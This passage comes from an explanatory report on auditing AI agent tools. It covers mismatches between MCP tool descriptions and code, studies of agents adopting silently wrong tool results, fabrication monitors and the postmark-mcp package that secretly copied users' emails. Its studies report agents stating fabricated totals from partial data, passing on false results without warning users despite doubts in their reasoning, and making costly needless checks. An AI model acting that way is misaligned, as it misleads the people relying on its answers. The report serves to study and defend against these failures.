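They treat a tool as two parts: the text that a model can see (the name, input schema and description) and the code. Both parts can be compared on function, which is the task the tool performs, and on effects, which are the things it does to its surroundings along the way. A tool has a description-code inconsistency if:

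(claimed function ≠ actual function) or (actual effects ⊈ declared effects)

A tool is inconsistent if its functions don't exactly match its description, whether it does more or less than promised. It is also inconsistent if it has effects that the description doesn't declare, since the symbol ⊈ means "are not all among". A declared effect doesn't have to occur, so a tool is still consistent if its description warns that it writes a log file and it never writes one.

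Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool that searches files.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage and adds the matches |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
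| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user of the machine full access to the searched folder |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

The first four subtypes concern function and the last three concern effects, though one tool can have both kinds of mismatch. Searching cloud storage is an extra function because it changes the results, while uploading the search term is an effect because the results stay the same.

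Two of the subtypes depend heavily on judgement. A description such as "Process local files" is true but too vague for a model to know what will happen, so this subtype overlaps with the description-quality grades that some catalogues publish. The formal definition of resource overconsumption doesn't set a threshold, so a reviewer has to decide how much disk space or computing time a tool can use before its description should mention it.

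### Mismatches in published servers

One public server had a tool described as providing real-time weather forecasts by city or district, but the tool's code looked up exchange rates. The function was named `query_exchange_rates` and took two currency codes, so the developer probably copied the description from another tool. A model might detect the contradiction from the name and arguments, but if it relied on the description, it would choose the tool for a weather question and get an error or an exchange rate.

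Another tool's description was "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." (OCR is software that reads text from images.) The code uploaded the PDF to an outside service. Shi and colleagues took the description to mean that the conversion happens on the user's machine, and classed the tool as both overclaimed functionality and data leakage. But "local" could describe only where the file is stored, which would make the description true but incomplete. On either reading, a user with a confidential contract would want to know about the upload.

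A third tool submitted orders to a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, a confirmation prompt required the user's explicit approval first, but the code sent orders without prompting the user. The developer may have expected the host application to ask, since the MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call. But the tool did nothing to ensure that the host would ask, so a user who relied on the description could lose money on an order they never approved.

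Some mismatches involved only a line or two of code. A tool for repeating a message back to the user also returned a secret key from the server's settings. A tool for saving generated code also made the saved file executable. Shi and colleagues don't try to establish whether the developers intended these mismatches. A description can become wrong because someone changes the code and forgets to update the text.

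### How DCIChecker works

Shi and colleagues built a static scanner called DCIChecker to find such mismatches in MCP servers written in Python.

DCIChecker first searches a server's code for the four usual ways of registering a tool. For each tool, it collects the name, input schema, description and entry point (the function that runs when an agent calls the tool). If the developer hasn't written a description for the model, the Python toolkit for MCP uses the comment at the top of the function. If there is no comment either, the model gets no description. In the study, 2,170 of the 19,200 tools (11.3%) had no description to compare with their code.

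DCIChecker next gathers the code that determines what the tool does. It starts at the entry point and follows calls to the project's other functions, up to three levels deep. It skips common libraries, such as those for arithmetic, and separately lists calls that could have side effects, such as sending data over the network, deleting a file or reading a stored key. Three levels are usually enough, since about 85% of the 9,975 tools that Shi and colleagues examined used no more than two levels of the project's own code.

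DCIChecker then gives the description and the gathered code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts, asking in one whether they are consistent and in the other whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model answers "consistent" or names a subtype of mismatch, and explains why. DCIChecker accepts matching answers. If the answers differ, even only on the subtype, it gives the model both explanations in a third prompt and tells it to decide, ignoring trivial differences.

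Both questions are necessary because a question's wording affects the model's answer. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 real tools, 197 of which had descriptions that didn't match their code. With only the first question, the model found 93 of the 197 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. With only the second, it found all 197 but wrongly flagged 53 of the 203 consistent tools. The full method found 192 with 8 false alarms, and needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools. A registry that only asked a model whether each description matched its code could therefore miss about half of the mismatches.

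### One tool in nine

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 2,214 Python servers from the marketplace collection that Guo, Hao and colleagues assembled in 2025. DCIChecker flagged a mismatch in 1,907 (11.2%) of the 17,030 tools that had a description to compare. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, 35% of the total. The share of servers is higher because a server typically offers several tools and is counted if any of them is flagged.

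About three-quarters of the flagged tools functioned differently from their descriptions, and the rest had undeclared effects. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4%. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe features they intend to add but haven't yet written.

The mismatches were concentrated in relatively few servers. The 183 servers with at least three flagged tools were 8% of all servers but had 60% of the flagged tools. Mismatches in the same server also tended to be similar. In servers with more than one mismatch, 66% of the flagged tools had that server's most common subtype, so a reviewer who finds one overclaiming tool has reason to check the server's other tools for the same fault.

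### Why security scanners miss most mismatches

Shi and colleagues also ran four security scanners on the 197 real mismatches and on 280 synthetic ones. They made the synthetic set from tools whose descriptions and code agreed. A language model wrote altered versions, and a person chose the best, giving 40 examples of each subtype.

| Program | What it is for | Real mismatches found (of 197) | Synthetic mismatches found (of 280) |
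|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Comparing descriptions with code | 192 | 263 |
| Agent Scan (Snyk) | Finding security risks in agent tools | 50 | 69 |
| Bandit | Finding security flaws in Python code | 34 | 58 |
| MCP-Shield | Finding security risks in MCP servers | 21 | 8 |
| Semgrep | Finding risky patterns in code | 5 | 12 |

The other four programs' developers built them for different problems, so the low numbers don't mean that they work badly. A weather tool that returns exchange rates may have no security flaw. A security scanner is more likely to flag a mismatch that involves a risky operation. Bandit flagged 31 of the 40 synthetic data leaks, probably because it checks how code uses the network, but only 1 of the 40 tools that performed the wrong task.

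The comparison on real tools also favours DCIChecker, because 192 of the 197 mismatches were in the test only because DCIChecker had flagged them. The test would therefore barely show whether another scanner is good at finding mismatches that DCIChecker overlooks. Shi and colleagues also don't report how many consistent tools the other scanners flagged. Some of Agent Scan's 50 detections could be about something unrelated to the mismatch.

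The synthetic set avoids the first problem, but its examples follow the same seven subtypes that DCIChecker's prompts describe. DCIChecker still found only 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions, by far its worst result for any subtype.

### How many mismatches does DCIChecker miss?

To test DCIChecker, Shi and colleagues randomly chose 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two researchers checked every tool, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 8 of the flagged tools were consistent and 5 of the passed tools had a mismatch. DCIChecker had therefore caught 192 of the 197 real mismatches in the sample, which gives its reported recall of 97.5%.

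Sampling equal numbers of passed and flagged tools makes recall look too high. In the full dataset, DCIChecker passed 15,123 tools and flagged 1,907, or about eight passed for every flagged tool. Each miss in the sample therefore represents about eight times as many tools as each detection.

The correction below is a calculation from the paper's figures, not a result that Shi and colleagues report. It applies the error rates in the sample to the full dataset:

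- mismatches found: 1,907 × 192/200 = 1,831
- mismatches missed: 15,123 × 5/200 = 378
- recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) = 83%

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only 5 misses in a sample of 200 passed tools. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passed tools that are misses is 0.8% to 5.7%, so recall could be anywhere from 68% to 94%. Checking more of the passed tools would narrow the range.

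DCIChecker is still useful at 83% recall, since 96% of its alarms in the sample were correct. But a clean result is weaker evidence than one would expect from the headline figure, and the true share of mismatched tools is probably somewhat higher than the flagged share. The same calculation gives about 2,209 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with a description.

*Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called SkillScope on 4,556 skills that include code. SkillScope looks for security-relevant behaviour that the description doesn't cover, such as using a password or sending data to an outside service. Two reviewers independently checked every skill without seeing SkillScope's results, so recall could be calculated without reweighting. They confirmed 428 mismatches, of which SkillScope had found 413, a recall of 96.5%. Its precision was 84.8%.

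However, each reviewer finished in about nine working days, which is around 500 skills a day. At roughly one skill a minute, they had very little time to read the instructions and source code. If they overlooked mismatches that SkillScope also missed, its true recall is lower.

### An earlier count of MCP servers

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which predates DCIChecker, examined 10,240 MCP servers with a program called MCPDiff. MCPDiff traces which functions in a server call one another, and a language model summarises what each chain of functions does. The model also summarises the features described in the README and other project files. MCPDiff then converts both sets of summaries into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measures how closely they match.

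The documentation and code matched fully in 5,303 servers and by at least 80% in another 3,544. They matched by 40% to 80% in 1,079 servers and by less than 40% in 314. These last two groups make up 13.6% of the total, which is the study's estimate of the share of servers with substantial mismatches.

This figure can't be compared directly with DCIChecker's 35% of servers. MCPDiff covers only behaviour that the documentation omits, because Li and colleagues were interested in hidden risks. It leaves out overclaiming, where the documentation claims features that the code lacks, which is the most common subtype in the later study. MCPDiff also grades each server as a whole, so one seriously misleading tool may hardly affect the result if the server has many accurate ones.

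The two programs also read different text. MCPDiff uses project files written mainly for people, and DCIChecker uses the descriptions that servers send to the model. Li and colleagues give the example of `longport-mcp`, a server for a trading service, whose documentation doesn't mention that it can submit and cancel orders. That omission matters to someone deciding whether to install it, but the model isn't misled if the server clearly describes the tool for submitting orders. Another example, `mcpx-py`, contains an undocumented function that can shut down any program on the machine. The danger to an agent's user depends on whether any of the tools can reach that function.

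Li and colleagues didn't report a test of MCPDiff's accuracy. Shi and colleagues had no runnable version of MCPDiff, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Their copy found 90 of the 197 real mismatches and 112 of the 280 synthetic ones. As its design would suggest, it did well on data leaks (38 of 40) and badly on overclaiming (11 of 40).

In the study, servers with a match below 40% became rarer as GitHub stars increased, from 3.5% of those with fewer than 10 stars to none of the 19 with at least 10,000. But full matches also became rarer, falling from 53% of the least popular servers to 29% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars, so a high star count doesn't guarantee complete documentation. Popular projects may have more features and therefore more to leave out of the documentation.

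### Why estimates for skills range from 9% to 80%

In studies of skills, the mismatch rate depends heavily on how the researchers define a mismatch. A review by He and colleagues found mismatches in 9.4% of skills. Wu, Li and Liu found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry (*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, 2026).

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as the description. He and colleagues counted the whole SKILL.md file, including the detailed instructions. Wu and colleagues counted only the metadata, such as the short description and declared permissions, and treated everything else, including the instructions, as part of what the skill does. If the short description doesn't mention reading files but the instructions do, the skill has a mismatch in the second study and may have none in the first.

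The teams also counted different kinds of mismatch. He et al. excluded cases where the code only added detail to something the description already covered, such as the exact location of a report the skill was supposed to write. These cases made up another 24.3% of the skills they studied. Wu et al. compared lists of 29 capabilities and counted any difference in either direction, including permissions that a skill declared but never used.

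Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also used a broad definition in *SkillConsist*, but had people check the results. Their reviewers found a mismatch in 259 of the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub (52%). When they ran an adapted version of SkillScope on the same 500 skills, it found only 2 of the 259. SkillScope looks for undeclared security-relevant behaviour, whereas most of the mismatches in the benchmark were missing features or direct contradictions. Meng and colleagues left DCIChecker out of the comparison because no public version was available.

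The researchers' own program, SkillConsist, found 87% of the inconsistent ClawHub skills, and 87% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. But it found only 56% of the individual mismatches, so a developer who fixes everything it reports may still have an inconsistent skill.

Most mismatches probably come from carelessness rather than malice. Wu and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to classify 163,754 of the mismatches they found, and attributed 81% to oversight and 19% to hostile intent. This split is only a rough guide because they didn't check the labels against human judgements. Still, it suggests that registries could prevent many mismatches by asking developers to correct their descriptions.

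### What a mismatch does to an agent's work

A mismatch matters most if it changes the result of a task. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 49 tasks designed around mismatches in real skills from GitHub. The most direct way to do each task relied on the faulty part of the skill. Agents attempted every task with no skill, with the original skill, and with a version in which the researchers had repaired only the mismatch. The score is the average share of automatic checks that the agent's work passed.

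| Model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 74% | 88% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50% | 71% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 87% | 89% |

All three models did much better with a faulty skill than with none, so rejecting every inconsistent skill would also remove useful ones. Repairing the skill added 14 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a gain small enough to be chance.

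The agents almost always read the skill, so their results differed because of what they did next. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because of the mismatch in 30% of its runs, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which more often worked around the problem. Overclaiming caused 41 of the 97 of these failures across the three models. When the documentation and code directly contradicted each other, agents still passed the relevant checks in 13 of 18 runs.

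Fan and colleagues chose tasks that would expose the mismatches, so their results show what can happen when an agent encounters one, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Agents may also find it harder to recover from a mismatch in an MCP tool, because they usually can't read the server's code, whereas they can often open a skill's scripts and see what is missing.

These results give an auditor with limited time reason to check for overclaims early, because overclaims are common and often lead to failure. Undeclared effects need a separate check, because a test of task success wouldn't reveal that a PDF converter uploads the user's files.

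### When comparing text and code isn't enough

All these programs need the tool's code, which isn't available for some hosted servers. An auditor can still read the hints that MCP lets a server attach to each tool, for example that the tool only reads data or that it may delete something. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in July 2026 and found that 26% had none of the four hints it looked for. The hints that do exist are unverified claims by the server's operator. The study didn't call any of the tools, and checking a hint against a tool's real behaviour would require a closer look at the implementation.

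Reading the code can still miss behaviour that depends on information available only when the tool runs. DCIChecker records the address a tool contacts if the developer wrote it into the code. If the tool reads the address from a settings file, DCIChecker inserts a placeholder, so the model can't determine whether the data goes to the user's own server or to a stranger's. The program built by Wu and colleagues also can't follow code that the tool selects or unpacks while running. Running the tool can reveal some of this behaviour.

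A tool's output can also be wrong when its description and code agree. Suppose the developers of the invented tool `convert_currency` correct its faulty division, but the outside service that supplies the "current" rate hasn't updated it for a week. The description promises a conversion at the current rate, and the code requests that rate and multiplies by it correctly. Comparing the two would reveal no mismatch, but the user would still get the wrong number of dollars.

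## What happens when a tool returns a wrong answer?

An agent may catch a wrong answer that an audit missed. Suppose `convert_currency`, the invented tool with the faulty division, returns 80 USD for 100 EUR. An agent that knows a euro is worth more than a dollar could notice that the result should be more than 100 USD. It could then work out the answer itself, warn the user, or still report 80 USD.

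An error is silent if the tool returns a wrong result without an error message. In an early study, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator. The models often copied the wrong output and did far worse than they had without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of them. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. Those models are now old and did not have to call the calculator themselves, but later studies have tested agents that make their own calls.

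### Feeding agents false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three kinds of tool. They changed the part of each tool's result that the answer depended on and checked whether the error appeared in the agent's final answer.

- With web search, agents answered 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current one.
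- With a sub-agent (another AI agent that handles part of a task), agents had to summarise research papers or novels. The sub-agent supplied a summary of each document in which one main claim was false.
- With a code executor, agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by writing and running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

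The adoption rate is the share of cases with false tool output in which the agent's final answer used the false content. The override rate is the same share, but only for items that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, if a tool returns false answers to 100 questions and the agent repeats 60 of them, its adoption rate is 60%. If the model could answer 50 of those questions without the tool, by the same two-of-three test, and the agent repeated the false answer to 20 of the 50, its override rate is 40%.

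| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages across the 14 models. Agents resisted absurd errors better, but when the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

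A model could adopt few of one tool's errors but many of another's. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong code outputs, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, but it adopted 67.7% of the false search answers.

Agents often missed errors like the one in `convert_currency`. The tool returns 80 USD instead of 125 USD, which is too low by a factor of 1.56 but has the right sign. In the code test, agents adopted 56% of the errors that kept the right sign and only 15% of those that reversed it.

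The search test was harsh, because the researchers removed the correct answer from every result. Searching again would only turn up more support for the false answer, whereas real sources often disagree. But much less false material can still mislead an agent. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that search repeatedly and write research reports. Adding a single misleading document raised the average share of reports with the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%.

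Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers, with override rates of 33% to 40%. They did better than the average of the original 14, but the override estimates are rough. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 55%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

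Errors can also build up when a task needs several tools. In another test, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98% when both tools worked, but fell to between 20% and 26% when both returned false results.

### When relying on a tool is right

A careful agent can still have a high adoption rate, because people give agents tools to provide information that the model lacks. A model's training data doesn't include today's exchange rate, for example, so the agent often has no better option than to accept the one a tool returns.

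The override rate addresses this objection by leaving out items the model couldn't answer on its own. If agents relied on tools only when they needed to, the override rate would be close to zero. With the code executor, the rate was almost as high as the adoption rate. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without the tool, yet they adopted the tool's wrong output on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve.

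Models abandoned correct answers for false search results at nearly the same rate whether the facts change quickly (56%) or never change (54%). The chance that a remembered fact is out of date could justify preferring a fresh search result in the first case, but not in the second. All 14 models knew that the dog Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the false results.

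The override rate can still count a lucky guess as knowledge. In a further test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts using a sub-agent's reading report, and the override rate was 92%. Without the report, the models saw only the questions and four options for each, and they were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. So some of the answers they abandoned were probably guesses, and it makes sense to drop a guess in favour of a report from a sub-agent that has read the text.

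Another way to judge an agent's reliance on a tool is to compare how it performs with false results and with no results, as *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) did. Agents that benefited from accurate tools could do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no tool results.

Too much checking is also wasteful. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which the models had to decide whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three decision points in 314 of the scenarios. The other six models often chose checks that cost more than they were expected to save. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios designed to test this. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 units but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

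These scenarios specified how the partner performed and what each action cost. An agent calling an unfamiliar tool usually lacks this information, so it can't calculate whether checking the answer is worthwhile. Even a rough estimate of how often the tool returns wrong answers would help.

### Doubts that users never see

An agent sometimes passes on a wrong result even when its reasoning contains signs of the error. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning in runs where agents had adopted a false result. Qwen3-30B-Think, a model whose full reasoning they could read, adopted 355 plausible but wrong outputs from the code executor. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these cases and included the correct value in 259, but the model never warned the user.

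Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained false search or code results included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned users in about half of such search runs, the figure was 1.5%.

The evidence on doubt is less clear for other models. The two GPT models examined mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 15% of their runs, but their developer provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may omit some mentions. The analysis also covered only runs in which the agent adopted the false result. In other runs, similar doubts may have led the agent to reject it.

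An operator who keeps an agent's reasoning can search it for such doubts before using an answer. This wouldn't catch every error, but it could reveal a problem that the final answer leaves out.

### Errors with and without a message

Agents are much better at noticing a fault when the tool reports it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials in which six models carried out tasks such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel in simulated environments. Most trials included one deliberate fault. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth returned a wrong value in the correct form, for example by moving a number up or down by 20% to 60%. (The converter's 80 USD is 36% too low.)

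A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan left out 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 936 | 91.3% |
| A wrong value in the correct form | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The last row is the false-alarm baseline. Agents reported a problem with about a quarter of correct results, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that coincided with a real error. Silent errors raised the reporting rate 32 percentage points above the baseline, and error messages raised it 64.5 points.

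All three error messages produced rates of about 91%, even though each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. `convert_currency` wouldn't produce an error message because the division runs without an error.

Kraishan also found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning. But when Yang and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning versions adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools. Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Kraishan's judge relied on what an agent wrote after the call, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

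### Wrong answers from incomplete data

A tool can also mislead an agent by returning only part of the data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied this with four models and 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. They introduced nine kinds of fault across 2,100 runs and compared the agents' answers with the correct ones.

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent added them up as if they were complete. It reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, which they use to mean stating a wrong or unsupported result as fact. Their definition is broader than the everyday one, since it covers an agent that calculated correctly from the data it had.

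Fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when the tool returned partial data, compared with 15.3% when the system refused permission to read a file. Agents denied permission usually reported that they couldn't get the data.

The researchers then kept the fault at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit message that the data was unavailable. They also reached the correct answer more often with the explicit message (60.5% of runs) than with partial data (42.0%), presumably because they looked for another source. A developer whose tool can't return complete data should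 therefore consider returning an error.

Agents rarely questioned the incomplete or garbled data. In 91% of runs with either fault, they repeated the call no more than once. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to give some protection, since fabrication across all faults rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers removed it.

### Do tool results carry special authority?

Agents might accept wrong results because they come from a tool, or they might accept the same claim from any source. Bronder tested this with Claude Opus 5 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026). The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it had too little information. Bronder placed a false code in either a tool result or an earlier statement by the assistant.

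In Bronder's preregistered test, the model adopted the false code in 7 of 24 trials when the code came from the tool result and in none of 24 when it came from the assistant's statement. An exploratory run four days earlier had produced a larger gap, with 14 of 24 for the tool result and none of 22 for the statement.

The advantage disappeared in a second preregistered test. Bronder placed two records in the same message, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. The model therefore didn't need the tool format to adopt the false code, and it may have followed whichever record the task told it to use. It also had no reason to suspect that the code was false, so adopting it wasn't necessarily a mistake in reasoning.

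In arithmetic tasks, Yang and colleagues found that six models adopted 40.2% of wrong numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. For web search, the rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool to use, so the source alone may not explain the gap in arithmetic. Even so, an agent's scepticism towards a number in a user's message doesn't reliably predict how it will treat the same number from a tool.

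### What reduces the errors

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the agent's prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three such instructions on six models. The table shows how much each instruction changed the adoption rate, in percentage points. Without an added instruction, the rate averaged 75.4% for search, 39.0% for the sub-agent and 40.2% for the code executor.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
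|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with what you know and what the task requires | −5.3 | −9.8 | −9.0 |
| If the result conflicts with these, verify it in a different way | −4.0 | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| If the evidence conflicts, tell the user | −2.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

The last two figures in the bottom row are small enough to be due to chance. The instruction to compare also made agents doubt correct results, which lowered their accuracy by 3.3 points with search and 4.5 with the sub-agent. The instruction to verify did not have this side effect, so the researchers recommend it as a starting point, but its benefit varied by model. It reduced GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of wrong code outputs by 29 points but had no clear effect on Gemma-4-31B with any of the tools.

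An instruction to verify conflicts works only if the agent notices a conflict. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. With this instruction, they treated 59.6% of silent errors as problems, compared with 60.6% without it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it was 38% before the instruction and 40% after.

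Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that combines a stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the numbers in an agent's answer appear in the tool results or follow from them. If they don't, the monitor has the agent revise its answer. The monitor reduced fabrication to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

But with partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A total of $32,000 passes the check because it matches the rows the agent received. The monitor's code would also accept 80 USD from `convert_currency` because that number is in the tool's output.

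To catch such an error, the agent needs information from outside the faulty tool. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a second tool that always returned the correct colour code. The model used it in all 144 trials and adopted none of the 96 false codes. This is an ideal case, because the second tool was free and always right. An agent converting currency could compare the result with another provider's rate, as long as the two services don't share a faulty source.

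Retraining has had less effect so far. Yang and colleagues applied four training methods to three models for web search. Only one method lowered adoption in all three, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

### Could a good trust score make agents less careful?

If an agent takes a high trust score to mean that a tool's answers are reliable, it might check them less, which would make a wrong answer more harmful.

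Yang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They labelled the reliability of false search results as High or Low and told six models to consider the labels. On average, the models adopted 70.3% of the false answers labelled Low and 74.9% of those labelled High, compared with 75.4% of those with no label.

The researchers also compared the conditions using only questions where the agent received the false answer under both conditions being compared. Compared with no label, a Low label reduced adoption of the false answer by 4.0 percentage points. A High label raised it by 0.7 points, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 2.1). The difference between High and Low was 4.4 points. Labels can therefore affect how much agents rely on a result, but these data don't show that agents trust a result more with a favourable label than with none.

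The results don't show that the High label increased trust, but they don't rule it out either. Only the models given labels were told to consider reliability, and that instruction may have made them more careful in general. Adoption was about 2 points lower even when the label named Wikipedia or Reuters as the source. More caution overall could have hidden an increase in trust from the High label. Testing the instruction without any label would separate the two effects.

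Source labels had small effects overall. Naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X reduced adoption by 1.7 to 3.0 points, and only the effect for X remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the researchers added labels without telling the models to consider them, no label had a significant average effect.

Unlike the labels, which described individual search results, trust scores describe a whole tool, and agents usually don't see them when they make a call. The experiment also included only false results, so it can't show whether a Low label would make agents reject correct ones. Bronder's exploratory test suggests it might. When extra information marked a record as unchecked, Claude Opus 5 adopted the false code about as often as before (15 of 24 trials instead of 14), but used a correct code in only 3 of 12 trials instead of 11. The extra information added ten fields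 to the record, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop.

An agent can also ignore information about a tool's reliability. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicted the subject of a research paper. The models could make a separate call to get a score meant to flag predictions likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, the largest model requested only the prediction. Its answers matched the tool's at least 97% of the time. These models are old, and their prompt encouraged them to use the tool, but the result suggests that tools should return warnings with their answers.

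The opposite mistake is to read too much into a favourable check. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool to verify some evidence. The tool couldn't check whether the events were physically possible given their locations, but the model concluded that the timestamps were verified and consistent. An agent could misread a trust score in the same way, by treating a check of a package's maintenance as a check of its answers.

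No one has yet tested whether real trust scores have this effect. Until someone does, an operator can use the scores to choose which tools to install but leave them out of the agent's prompt. The agent would lose little, because a score can't help it decide whether 100 EUR is worth 80 USD.

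## Can a tool change after it has passed an audit?

An audit describes one copy of a tool at one moment. The developer may release a new version the next day, or one of the tool's dependencies may change. The operator of a hosted server can replace its code without telling anyone. A stranger may take over an abandoned account and control what a registry's listing points to. Even if the tool stays the same, the agent's software can alter its results before the model reads them.

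Users often receive updates without asking for them. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, note that many people start MCP servers with the command `npx`, which fetches the newest version from npm every time if the configuration is set to "latest". The host then collects the new tool descriptions and passes them to the model without validating them.

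### One added line

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` was sending its users' emails to its developer. The package was an MCP server that let agents send messages through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi counted 15 versions that worked as expected before version 1.0.16 added a single line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email.

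Postmark was not involved in the package. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the developer had copied the code of a legitimate GitHub project with the same name. Postmark maintained that project but had not published it on npm.

Most hygiene signals would have looked normal. The developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The package had recent releases and about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi found no other changes in version 1.0.16, so a check of its licence, dependencies or description would have given the same result as before. If the package's npm page linked to Postmark's repository, Scorecard would have graded that repository and missed the added line.

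The best warning sign was who published the package. Postmark advises users to avoid any package presented as Postmark's that isn't listed in its official documentation. The agents using the tool had little chance of noticing the change, because every email still reached its intended recipient.

Users may have had very little time to come to trust the package before it turned malicious, although Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust built up over time. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, and puts total downloads at 1,643. Koi, which sells software for detecting such changes, estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on a guess that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use.

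The developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch. The Stack pointed out that people who had already installed it still had to remove it themselves.

### How often listings change

To find out how common changes are, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole official MCP Registry in August 2026. This single snapshot included the registry's record of every version a developer has published. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and hosted addresses with those of the next.

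Just over half of these servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server kept the same identifiers while its description or destination changed.

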